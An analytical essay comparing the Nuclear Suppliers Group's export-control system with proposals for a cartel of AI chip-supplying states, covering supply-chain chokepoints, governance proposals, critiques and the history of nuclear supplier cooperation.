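# The Nuclear Suppliers Group as a model for a semiconductor supplier cartel

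## How the Nuclear Suppliers Group works, and what a chip version would control

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an informal group of 48 governments whose countries export nuclear goods, including uranium, reactors, enrichment equipment, and ordinary industrial machinery that could also help build a bomb. Members agree on common conditions for selling these goods, and each applies them through its own export laws. The group first met in 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device. Some writers on AI governance think a similar arrangement could work for AI chips, the high-end processors that train and run large AI models in data centres. Firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea dominate the making of those chips.

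The argument for copying the NSG is that an agreement among suppliers needs only the suppliers to join. A treaty on dangerous uses of AI would bind only the states that joined it, so it would need the signatures of the governments with most reason to stay out. If a few states make something that everyone else needs and can't make at home, they can agree on terms of sale that every buyer has to accept. Nuclear exporters have had common rules of this kind since 1978. There are far fewer chip suppliers, they are mostly on good terms with one another, and one step of manufacture depends on a single company.

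That is the strongest version of the case. How much of it holds up depends partly on how nuclear exporters behave, and they act less like a cartel than the comparison suggests.

### The rules nuclear exporters follow

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's own paper gives the fullest description of how it works. The paper forms the body of the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), issued when Argentina chaired the group. Members meet once a year and decide everything by consensus, so one objection can block a change. The group has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes documents, the United States runs the information-sharing system, and Germany hosts the website.

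The guidelines are not legally binding in themselves. Members commit to applying them through national legislation, but there is no formal mechanism to enforce compliance, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Each government decides its own licence applications, and members don't vote on individual sales. The NSG sets conditions for exports but, unlike an oil cartel, has no means of capping supply. According to Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025) in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, many developing countries still call it a cartel because they see a club of rich exporters denying them technology they have a right to.

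The need for consensus can block even routine decisions. Maletta and colleagues report that on several occasions since 2022 the members could not agree on the public statement that normally follows the annual meeting. Technical work has continued, however. Slides from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) show that in 2025 members adjusted the temperature range at which controls apply to turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand. The group publishes such changes every year, and the IAEA issues a consolidated text every three years. Each government chooses which of the two to wait for before updating its own list, so members' lists can differ for a while.

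The group keeps two lists, and the difference between them matters for chips. The trigger list covers nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it: reactors, enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and their parts. Exporting any of these triggers a requirement for international safeguards (inspections) in the receiving country. The dual-use list covers goods that ordinary industry also buys. Members added it in 1992, after Iraq had used uncontrolled industrial goods in a secret weapons programme. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, explains that the guidelines for dual-use goods give criteria for judging the risk of misuse instead of fixed conditions of supply.

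The main condition for trigger-list goods is full-scope safeguards, meaning that a country without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material and activities, wherever the material came from, before a member will sell it a listed item. The *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* leave a narrow exception for transfers essential to the safe operation of an existing facility, and in 2008 the members made a much larger exception for India. Enrichment and reprocessing equipment, which can lead directly to bomb material, comes under stricter terms. Even if a sale meets every formal condition, a supplier should refuse it unless satisfied that the goods will stay out of a weapons programme.

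### One application, from the form to the licence

Suppose an American company wants to sell a mass spectrometer to a university in a country without nuclear weapons. A mass spectrometer sorts atoms by mass. Geologists use them, but people enriching uranium also use them to measure the level of enrichment, which is why some models are on the dual-use list.

The application goes to the Department of Commerce. Applications to export reactor equipment go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead, and those for reactor know-how go to the Department of Energy, as the NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains. The official then weighs the factors listed in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), which members have since revised. These include whether the country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and has safeguards on all its peaceful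 nuclear work. The official also considers whether the instrument suits the stated purpose and whether that purpose suits a university. Other factors are whether the buyer has been caught making clandestine purchases or been turned down before, and whether the country's export controls are so weak that the instrument might end up elsewhere.

Before approving the sale, the official should also obtain a written statement from the university of how and where it will use the instrument, and a written assurance that nobody will use it for nuclear explosives or for fuel-cycle work outside safeguards. If the country doesn't adhere to the NSG guidelines, it has to promise to ask for American consent before passing the instrument on.

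Now suppose Germany refused the same university a spectrometer last year. Germany will have notified the other members, and under a procedure dating from 1992, the United States should not approve the sale without first consulting Germany. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, calls this the "no undercut policy". Despite that name, the group's own text requires only consultation, so the United States can still approve the sale afterwards. The procedure is still useful because without it, a German refusal might do little except send the order to an American competitor, and Germany would have less reason to refuse.

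An item that falls just short of the list's technical thresholds may still need a licence. Since 2004 the guidelines have had a "catch-all" clause, under which members should require a licence for unlisted goods if the buyer may intend them for nuclear explosives.

If Commerce grants the licence, the instrument ships, and the NSG guidelines do not provide for an inspector to visit the university and check what the instrument is measuring. The terms would be much stricter for a pump built for a reactor's cooling system. The buyer's government, as well as the buyer, would have to give formal assurances and protect the pump against theft, and the country's whole nuclear programme would already have to be open to IAEA inspection.

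The NSG publishes no figures on how often its members refuse exports. It says that few members of the treaty have ever been refused a listed item, and that nearly all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. The closest public figures are European and cover all dual-use goods, not only nuclear ones. Maletta and colleagues cite 813 licence denials by EU members in 2022, equal in value to 0.04 per cent of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world.

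### The treaty and the inspectors

The NSG is only one part of nuclear export control. The legal duty comes from Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Every party to the treaty commits not to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material involved is under safeguards. The treaty never defines "especially designed or prepared". A smaller group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, began meeting in 1971 to work out what the phrase covered, and its work produced the first trigger list.

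Speaking for the NSG's chair, Tropepi (2026) pointed out in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* that Article III.2 also doesn't cover technology, such as reactor design information, or dual-use goods. The NSG guidelines cover both.

The IAEA checks what happens to the uranium, so NSG members don't need to find out for themselves. According to Maletta and colleagues, 182 states had full-scope safeguards agreements with the agency at the end of 2024, and 142 of those had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities. So when an NSG member makes safeguards a condition of sale, most buyers have already agreed to them, and the IAEA already has the staff and the right of entry to carry out inspections.

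This somewhat weakens the argument for a chip group, which is that suppliers can govern a technology without a universal treaty. The NSG rests on a nearly universal treaty, and its most demanding rule amounts to a requirement that buyers admit the treaty's inspectors. The dual-use controls are the part of the nuclear system that works without inspectors, and there members rely on a risk assessment, the buyer's word and whatever their intelligence services know. An AI chip looks much more like the spectrometer than the reactor pump, because the same processor can model protein folding and help to design a weapon.

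### Who makes an AI chip

A chip group would have plenty to withhold, though. An AI chip goes through about seven steps, and a few firms have most of the business at nearly every one.

Design is the first step in making a chip, and American companies do most of it. By most estimates, Nvidia had about four-fifths or more of the market for AI processors in 2024 and 2025. Its main rivals outside China are AMD and the in-house chips of Google and Amazon, all of them American. Engineers use specialised software to lay out a chip's billions of transistors. Three companies had about three-quarters of world sales of that software in 2024: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in the United States.

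A factory then prints the design onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells EUV machines. This is the clearest chokepoint in the chain, a step that so few firms can perform that withholding it stops production of the finished product. A factory also needs hundreds of other machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States are among the leading makers of machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. Tokyo Electron in Japan has about 90% of the market for machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and later develop them.

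Japan's position in the chip supply chain is strongest in materials. Its firms make about nine-tenths of the light-sensitive chemicals for advanced chips and about half of the world's silicon wafers. One Japanese firm, Ajinomoto, supplies nearly all of the insulating film inside high-end chip packages.

Fabrication is concentrated mainly in Taiwan. TSMC earned about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 and makes around nine-tenths of the most advanced processors, some of them now in Arizona. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the only other companies close to the technological frontier.

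AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. South Korea leads this market. SK Hynix had more than half of it in 2025, and Samsung and the American firm Micron shared nearly all the rest. In the last step, called advanced packaging, a manufacturer joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does most of this as well, mainly in Taiwan.

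The five-state map slightly oversimplifies the supply chain. ASML's machines depend on mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss makes, so Germany also controls a chokepoint, though it isn't one of the five. ASML builds the light source for its EUV machines in California, which gives the United States leverage over a Dutch product. China designs and fabricates AI chips at home, though they are less advanced and made without EUV.

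A chip group would control both finished chips and the means of making them, such as EUV machines. Nuclear exporters draw a similar distinction between reactor fuel and enrichment plants. A country that buys fuel has to keep coming back for more, but one that buys an enrichment plant may never need a fuel supplier again, which is one reason to guard the plant more closely.

### Where the two systems match

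The comparison is weakest on membership. Russia and China both belong to the NSG; the Soviet Union was at the first London meetings, and China joined in 2004. They helped to write the rules they apply, and either can block a change. China has also sided with the critics by sponsoring United Nations resolutions that object to export controls on peaceful technology. The proposed chip group would leave out China, which is both a huge customer and the state most determined to become a supplier. In the NSG, rivals have agreed on terms for third parties. A chip group without China would be a different kind of arrangement, even if its documents looked similar, because partners would be agreeing on terms for a rival.

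Taiwan raises a smaller difficulty. The other four chip-supplying states belong to both the NSG and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a broader export-control group for arms and dual-use goods. Taiwan belongs to neither, and most governments don't recognise it as a state. A chip group would not work without Taiwan, which makes so many of the chips, so the members would have to find some way to include it.

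| Part of the system | Nuclear goods | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' group | NSG: 48 governments, including Russia and China | None yet; the proposal is for five members, without China |
| Legal duty behind it | Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article III.2 | None |
| Forbidden use | Nuclear explosives, and fuel-cycle work outside safeguards | No agreed definition |
| Goods made for the purpose | Trigger list | AI chips, though the same chips also do ordinary work |
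| Goods that free a buyer from its suppliers | Enrichment and reprocessing equipment | EUV machines and other advanced chipmaking tools |
| Goods with many uses | Dual-use list | Design software, materials, older chipmaking tools |
| Licensing | Each member, under its own law | Each state, under its own law |
| Refused sales | Members notify one another and consult before selling | No procedure that covers all five |
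| Condition on the buyer's whole programme | Full-scope safeguards | None |
| Inspection of use | IAEA, for nuclear material | None: no international body checks what buyers compute |

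## The theoretical case for and against a chip cartel

Nuclear exporters control materials and machines partly because nobody can take back knowledge once it has spread. Supporters of a chip group apply the same reasoning to AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They compare the inputs to an AI system (data, algorithms, skilled people and computing hardware, or "compute") and conclude that governments can control compute most easily.

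### Four properties of compute

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large building with a heavy power supply. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, once Nvidia's leading AI chip, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is also excludable, because anyone who wants to use a chip must either have it or rent time on it from a holder who can cut off access at any time. Published data and algorithms can't be withheld this way, since anyone can copy them. Compute is quantifiable too, because officials can count chips and look up how fast each one runs, which they can't do with talent. Finally, the supply chain is so concentrated that a single firm carries out some of the steps.

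Detectability and quantifiability matter mostly after a sale, for tracking where the chips went, and even then a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. A cartel depends on the other two properties, excludability and the concentration of the industry. Sastry and colleagues use "excludability" to mean that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it. That doesn't prevent an outsider from making another chip. Only the concentration of the industry does that, and Sastry and colleagues accept that it could change.

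### The comparison with uranium

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare making an AI model to making nuclear material. Miners extract uranium ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or bomb material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors could monitor them.

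The analogy between chips and uranium is loose, as acknowledged in a footnote in the appendix. Uranium is the material being processed, whereas chips do the processing, so a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. This matters for exporters because NSG members restrict centrifuge exports much more tightly than fuel exports.

Sastry and colleagues concede other differences. A capable AI model has far more uses than enriched uranium. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border, and inspectors can't use the physical measurements that help them track nuclear material. The nuclear rules also took decades to develop, usually in response to crises.

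The most damaging concession is that a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model, lets its holder skip training altogether, whereas a bomb design is of little use to a country without the nuclear material. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a chip cartel could not recall them after their release.

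### Counting manufacturers

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) supports the claim that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods by comparing the number of suppliers. Belfield reports that each dual-use good under the NSG has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

The nuclear figure is hard to check. Sastry and colleagues give the same range, but the two papers amount to one piece of evidence, because Belfield co-wrote that paper too and both cite the same source, Doyle's *Nuclear Safeguards, Security, and Nonproliferation* (2019), a 480-page edited reference book. Neither paper gives a chapter or page, or explains how the count was made.

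Even if the figure is right, the comparison is uneven because it sets goods that ordinary industry buys against the tightest bottlenecks in chipmaking. A uranium centrifuge would be a fairer match for an EUV machine, but the figure excludes centrifuges because they are on the NSG's trigger list.

A count of firms also doesn't show where they are. NSG members could, at least in principle, control exports of a valve with 59 makers if all of them were in member countries, but if a valve had only six makers and one was outside the group, a determined buyer could turn to that one. *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (King's College London, 2016) addresses this more directly, with a table of the approximate number of producers in countries outside the NSG. A fuller assessment would also consider how much each firm can produce, how quickly a newcomer could match it, and how well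 a buyer could manage with an inferior product.

### Why one closed step can be enough

There is still something to Belfield's point, because a cartel doesn't need every step to be scarce. Take an imaginary country that wants 1 million AI chips a year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Foreign suppliers won't sell it finished chips, so it has to make its own, and each chip needs a printed processor, some memory and packaging. Using only its own industry, the country can print 50,000 processors, make memory for 400,000 chips and package 600,000. With imports, it could reach a million at each step. Its output is the lowest of the three figures:

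output = min(processors, memory, packaging)

| What suppliers withhold | Processors | Memory for | Packaging for | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the inputs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Lithography machines | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Lithography machines and memory | 50,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Lithography machines, after the country builds better ones | 700,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 700,000 |
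| Lithography machines and memory, after the country builds better machines | 700,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |

Withholding lithography machines cuts the target country's output by 95 per cent. Withholding memory as well makes no difference at first, because the country has no use for memory without processors, but it insures against the lithography restriction losing its effect. Years later, when the country has built machines that can print 700,000 processors, the lithography restriction matters much less and memory limits output instead.

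Real manufacturers have more options than this formula allows. Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts think a factory could make high-end chips without EUV machines, though significantly less efficiently. Developers can also use a larger number of weaker chips. With these alternatives, output would become much more expensive rather than hit a fixed cap.

The same numbers show why a chip cartel might hold together better than an oil cartel. Oil exporters all sell the same thing, so when one cuts back, another can take its customers. This gives every member a reason to cheat. Memory and lithography machines, however, are complements, meaning that a buyer needs both. If the Netherlands withheld its machines, South Korea would gain almost nothing by selling memory, because the imaginary country could print only 50,000 processors and already makes enough memory for 400,000 chips.

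South Korea would still lose money, because a Dutch decision would have stopped it from selling the buyer memory for 600,000 chips. South Korean firms would have little reason to cheat but a good reason to lobby for an end to the policy. The Netherlands would be under the most pressure, since the lack of its machines would limit the buyer's entire output and the buyer would pay a great deal for them. South Korea would again be tempted to cheat once the buyer could print 700,000 processors, because memory would then be worth selling.

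Some members' firms would be direct rivals from the start. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research to sell machines that etch chips and deposit their layers. If the United States blocks a sale by Lam, Tokyo Electron can take the order unless Japan blocks it too. Japanese firms also compete with ASML in older kinds of lithography, and American and South Korean firms compete in memory. For those goods, a chip group would need a procedure like the NSG's for consulting a government that has already refused a sale, and probably a stronger one.

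### What suppliers would do with their leverage

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of top AI chips to any country not found to meet safety and security standards for the largest training runs. An international AI agency would help set those standards.

The agreement would develop in four phases. Members would begin by giving each advanced chip a unique ID and recording its owner in a register. At first, reports from six companies would be enough for this. Members would then add random audits and a chain of custody, so that if a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. The third phase would put security features on the chips themselves. One feature would check a chip's location by timing its response to a coded signal, since a chip that is farther away than it should be takes longer to respond. Members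 would start cutting off countries outside the agency only in the fourth phase.

That fourth phase closely resembles the NSG's rule on full-scope safeguards, because sellers would judge a country's whole AI programme and not just the shipment. But Belfield's main models are the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, and he mentions the NSG only when counting manufacturers and in a footnote listing other export-control groups. Belfield thinks the agency would probably exclude China, and expects some large chip importers, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent the arrangement. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty already object that it allows some states to have a dangerous technology and forbids it to others.

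*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would offer buyers more in return. Members would commit to regulating advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits widely (especially with poorer countries), and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The third would rely partly on export controls, and a member that broke the rules would risk losing access to chips. Benefit-sharing is meant to compensate countries for the burden of regulation, although O'Keefe warns that a country might take the benefits and leave.

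The name "Chips for Peace" echoes Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and O'Keefe draws loosely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA but does not mention the NSG. In its early form, Chips for Peace could look like CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to communist countries during the Cold War. CoCom is probably a better precedent than the NSG for a five-member group without China, since CoCom's members were allies restricting a rival. O'Keefe accepts that the framework will be seriously weakened if China builds an independent chip industry and does not join.

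*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led from the start by both the United States and China. Its purpose would be to stop anyone, including those two countries, from building AI much smarter than people. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would also control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly to keep them from countries outside the agreement.

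This plan is the least like a club of five suppliers, but it most resembles the NSG in one way, because rival powers would agree on terms for everyone else. Chip suppliers would have a supporting role. So few factories make AI chips that inspectors could track new chips from the start. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections and limits on publishing nuclear research among their precedents. They also say that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

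Barnett, a co-author of that draft, asks for much less. In Barnett's view, governments needn't restrict AI development now, but they should preserve the option by keeping the chip supply chain concentrated. In particular, they should allow chipmaking equipment to spread only to places likely to accept inspections later. The nuclear precedent is START, the series of treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

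All of these plans depend on suppliers keeping their leverage for a long time. Belfield thinks the new institutions could take years or decades to build, and Barnett wants to preserve an option that governments may not use for years.

### Can outsiders get the input anyway?

Critics expect a chip cartel's leverage to run out. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that an export cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. It holds that plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition but chips do not, because smugglers can move chips, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms may reduce the number a developer needs.

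Raw materials are a weaker barrier to nuclear technology than this argument assumes. AI Frontiers describes the technology as dependent on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, but many countries have uranium ore, and nearly all plutonium is made in reactors. The ability to enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent fuel is scarce, but it is an industrial skill that a determined country can learn, much as it might learn to build lithography machines.

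The test is also too strict, because a cartel can be useful without a complete monopoly. The NSG controls some dual-use goods that are also produced outside the group, as the King's College London table shows. Refusing a sale can still delay a buyer, raise its costs, or force it to deal with a supplier whom intelligence agencies are watching. AI Frontiers accepts a version of this argument for chips, describing export controls as giving a country "a window of time before competitors catch up". The disagreement is over how long the window lasts and whether that is long enough to justify the controls.

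Supporters can point out that EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Barnett adds that new chipmaking processes have usually taken decades to mature. This is some evidence that a competitor would need a long time to catch up, but the first company's development time is a poor guide to the second's. The second company knows that the machine can work and may be able to hire people who have built one. The controls also give it a reason to try, as both Sastry and colleagues and AI Frontiers observe.

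Belfield also replies that chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a company with last year's chips soon falls behind, and suppliers can therefore keep their leverage by withholding the next generation. A country that has made enough enriched uranium for a bomb doesn't have to worry about it becoming outdated.

The strength of this reply depends on what the buyer wants. If it wants to compete with the leading developers, old chips are a serious handicap. If it wants one particular capability, such as help designing a weapon, old chips get more useful every year, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level. Barnett cites estimates that the computing required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 annually. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 24,300 chips to train today would take only 100 of the same chips five years from now. So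 a cartel might keep a country behind the leaders for a long time without keeping it below any fixed level of ability.

Chip ageing would also help less under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. If nobody may train a more powerful model, a country with old chips doesn't fall behind in the same way. This is partly why their plan involves tracking down existing chips and restricting research on algorithms. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world's total.

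### General use and gradual value

AI Frontiers also objects that AI is a general-purpose technology that can be useful in almost any industry. Nuclear power, by contrast, supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is the bomb. A chip cartel would therefore refuse many harmless sales in order to stop a few dangerous ones, and its members would struggle to define what they were trying to prevent.

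The usual answer is that the controls would cover very few chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. These figures help to show that a cartel could leave phones and laptops alone. They are much weaker evidence about the cost to sellers, because they are based on units and a single AI chip can sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

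Renting is a better answer, because a foreign hospital can use AI chips in an American data centre without owning one, and the provider can cut it off if it breaks the rules. Barnett recommends cloud access as a way to spread the benefits while keeping the chips in a few large, trackable buildings. But the customer has to trust a foreign government not to cut it off for some other reason, and a rival power is unlikely to do that for anything important.

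Openly released models strengthen the objection. If they are good enough for most business and military work, as AI Frontiers suggests they may be, countries will have less reason to accumulate restricted chips. This is a serious problem for denying a capability completely, but less so for limiting the scale of its use, because running one copy of a model takes a few chips while running it across an army or a national economy takes a great many. AI Frontiers also raises the possibility that more computing power would stop producing breakthroughs, which would make the best chips less important. In 2026, Barnett saw no clear sign of AI progress slowing.

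The remaining objection is that countries benefit from AI and nuclear weapons in different ways. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. According to AI Frontiers, AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, in that a country benefits more as its supply grows or improves, and there is no single moment of acquisition.

A chip cartel could be useful even if some chips got past it. Nuclear export controls fail in the way that matters most if a country gets enough uranium for one bomb, but a country that smuggles in a tenth of the AI chips it wanted is still short of the other nine-tenths. The rules for chips would be harder to set, however. Nuclear exporters can ask whether a country might build a bomb, while chip exporters would have to agree on how much computing power is too much for a particular buyer, and then agree again whenever the chips or the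 algorithms improved.

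## What nuclear supplier controls stopped and what they missed

Nuclear exporters have been agreeing on rules of this kind for about fifty years, but their group held no full meeting for more than a quarter of that time. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British government archives to explain why.

The group formed in response to India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied without international safeguards. The United States invited Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union to talks. The seven suppliers soon agreed on a list of nuclear goods and on most of the conditions of sale, including restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

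The seven supplier governments couldn't agree on full-scope safeguards because France objected. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and thought that tying exports to the treaty was discriminatory. French officials also wanted to avoid creating a nuclear version of CoCom. In mid-1975 British officials believed that four of the seven governments supported full-scope safeguards and that two more would go along if France did. By February 1978 the group had grown to 15 governments, and the guidelines it published that month required safeguards on the goods sold but not on the rest of the buyer's nuclear programme.

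The last full meeting had already taken place in September 1977. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to keep meeting, but France said another meeting would make developing countries think the suppliers were uniting against them. The new Carter administration cared most about reprocessing and moved that subject into a separate international study. Joseph Nye, the American official responsible, later told Stewart that the study had shelved the question of full-scope safeguards.

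### Pakistan's inverters

While the group was dormant, Pakistan built a uranium enrichment plant largely from goods that no control list covered. A. Q. Khan had obtained centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and used his contacts among its suppliers to buy parts.

One of those parts was the inverter, which changes the frequency of an electricity supply. Inverters run lifts and many other machines. Centrifuges need inverters with an unusually high frequency, but these had other buyers too, so they weren't "especially designed" for nuclear use and fell outside the trigger list.

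Britain learned in 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters for enrichment. In October 1978 an official at the Department of Trade was still worried that controls would affect ordinary exports, but accepted that requiring a licence was the only practicable way to stop a sale. Britain then approached other governments one at a time, starting with five countries that it believed made suitable inverters (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland), followed by six that it thought could make them. It did not approach a third group, which included the Soviet Union, China, India, South Korea and Brazil. Some governments agreed to control dual-use goods over the next few years, but the goods they covered varied widely, and Pakistan already had working centrifuges by 1978.

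Stewart thinks that if the group had kept meeting, it would probably have coordinated these controls. The dates make this less certain, because the group was still meeting in 1976 and for most of 1977, when Britain already had its first information, and it never seriously discussed dual-use goods. When Britain did act, it had reasons to avoid the group. France preferred informal contacts, and British officials feared that the Soviet Union would exploit the affair and that Pakistan might move closer to Moscow. Having a rival in the group made its rules broader but made members more careful about what they told one another. Five chip suppliers on good terms would have less of this problem.

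In 1981 Britain proposed controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee instead. That committee had a wider membership and drew its authority from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so developing countries were less likely to call it a club of nuclear haves. But its narrow mandate made it hard to control ordinary industrial goods.

### Iraq and the reforms of 1992

The suppliers met again in The Hague in March 1991, mainly because of the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, which had relied on foreign purchases much as Pakistan's had. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, later said that suppliers had known about the problem before Iraq, and that the war created the support needed for early agreement on reform.

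The working group drew up the dual-use arrangements in only four meetings over nine months. Members adopted them in 1992, sixteen years after Britain first received information about the inverters. So the technical work was fairly quick once governments wanted it, and most of the delay was political. An inverter that could drive a centrifuge in 1976 could still drive one in 1992, but chips change faster, so a chip group would have to repeat the technical work more often.

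Full-scope safeguards became a condition of supply at the same time. France, which had not been persuaded in 1975, accepted them because its own policy changed after the Cold War, not because other members offered a new argument. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1992. The United States and Germany already required full-scope safeguards under their own rules. With France in the treaty, every member of the group belonged to it, and the new condition did not affect trade among them.

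### When do supplier cartels hold?

The French veto looks like one government's stubbornness, but Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, offers a more general theory of when suppliers cooperate. Sellers who compete for a customer offer lower prices, better equipment and looser conditions. A buyer can play them off against one another, and its choices multiply as sellers enter the market. If it asks r of n sellers for bids at a time, the number of different groups it can choose is

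C(n, r) = n! / (r!(n − r)!)

With four bids, there are 210 possible groups if there are ten sellers, but only five if there are five sellers. Gheorghe adds that a buyer can't do this at all if there is only one seller. That has hardly ever been true of nuclear goods, but it is true of EUV machines.

A cartel removes the competition by holding sellers to the same terms. In Gheorghe's theory, only great powers can organise one, because only they are strong enough to pressure the other suppliers. This is easiest when there is one great power, harder when there are two, and hardest when there are several. Intense rivalry among them adds to the difficulty. *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe's later book, divides the history into three phases, which are set out below alongside Stewart's account of the suppliers' group.

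| Period | Market phase | Great powers | New nuclear-armed states | Suppliers' group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Competitive | Two, intense rivalry | 7 | None until after India's test |
| 1975–1990 | Regulated | Two, milder rivalry | 2 | Met until 1977, then no full meeting |
| 1991–2014 | Tightly controlled | One | 1, while South Africa disarmed | Met again from 1991; stronger rules from 1992 |

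The counts fit the theory, but they are small and depend on which states are included. Seven new nuclear states in thirty years is about one every four years, and two in the next sixteen is one every eight. Gheorghe doesn't include the United States or Britain among the countries that the market helped. Without them, the early rate falls to one every six years. Some scholars also don't count India as a nuclear-armed state from 1974, because it called its test a peaceful explosion. Without India as well, the early rate is one every seven and a half years, almost the same as in the "regulated" phase.

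The trade data are better evidence. Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975, and the few that followed came with strict safeguards. She therefore calls the NSG of the late Cold War "highly effective".

That is hard to reconcile with Stewart's finding that the group was incomplete and, for most of those years, not meeting. Part of the explanation is that Gheorghe and Stewart look at different goods. Gheorghe's trade figures count whole facilities but not components. Suppliers could keep refusing to sell reprocessing plants under the 1978 guidelines without meeting, and they largely did. Pakistan bought parts, which the guidelines didn't cover, and became one of the two new nuclear states of the period. In Gheorghe's favour, no country that first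 sought the bomb in those years got it.

Her case studies show how India in the 1950s got a reactor design from Britain, a reactor from Canada, and heavy water and later reprocessing technology from the United States, partly by letting each supplier know that others were interested. Britain, Canada and France competed hard for Indian business even though they were NATO allies. Good relations among the chip-supplying states would not by themselves stop their firms from competing in the same way.

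South Korea tried to buy heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France in the early 1970s. American intelligence thought it could have a bomb within ten years. The United States persuaded France to agree to withdraw in return for compensation, Canada threatened to hold back its reactors, and Washington threatened to cut off finance and nuclear trade. South Korea began to give way in January 1976. This is probably the clearest case of suppliers stopping a programme, but the group adopted its guidelines only that month, and the main cause was American pressure on South Korea, an ally, and on the other two sellers, France and Canada.

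Romania is a weaker example for the theory. In 1978, after the NSG had agreed its rules, a French company sold Romania hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium from spent fuel. The French terms involved less intrusive inspections than the American ones. Romanian scientists extracted plutonium about seven years later. Gheorghe argues that fear of full-scope safeguards stopped Romania from buying more, and that the stronger NSG then kept it from starting again. But Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, was overthrown in 1989, before the NSG met again, and the new government wanted a civilian programme.

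### Centrifuges without suppliers

Pakistan's purchases suggest that a better control list might have stopped Pakistan, but Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that any list could stop a determined country for long. He argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters can control.

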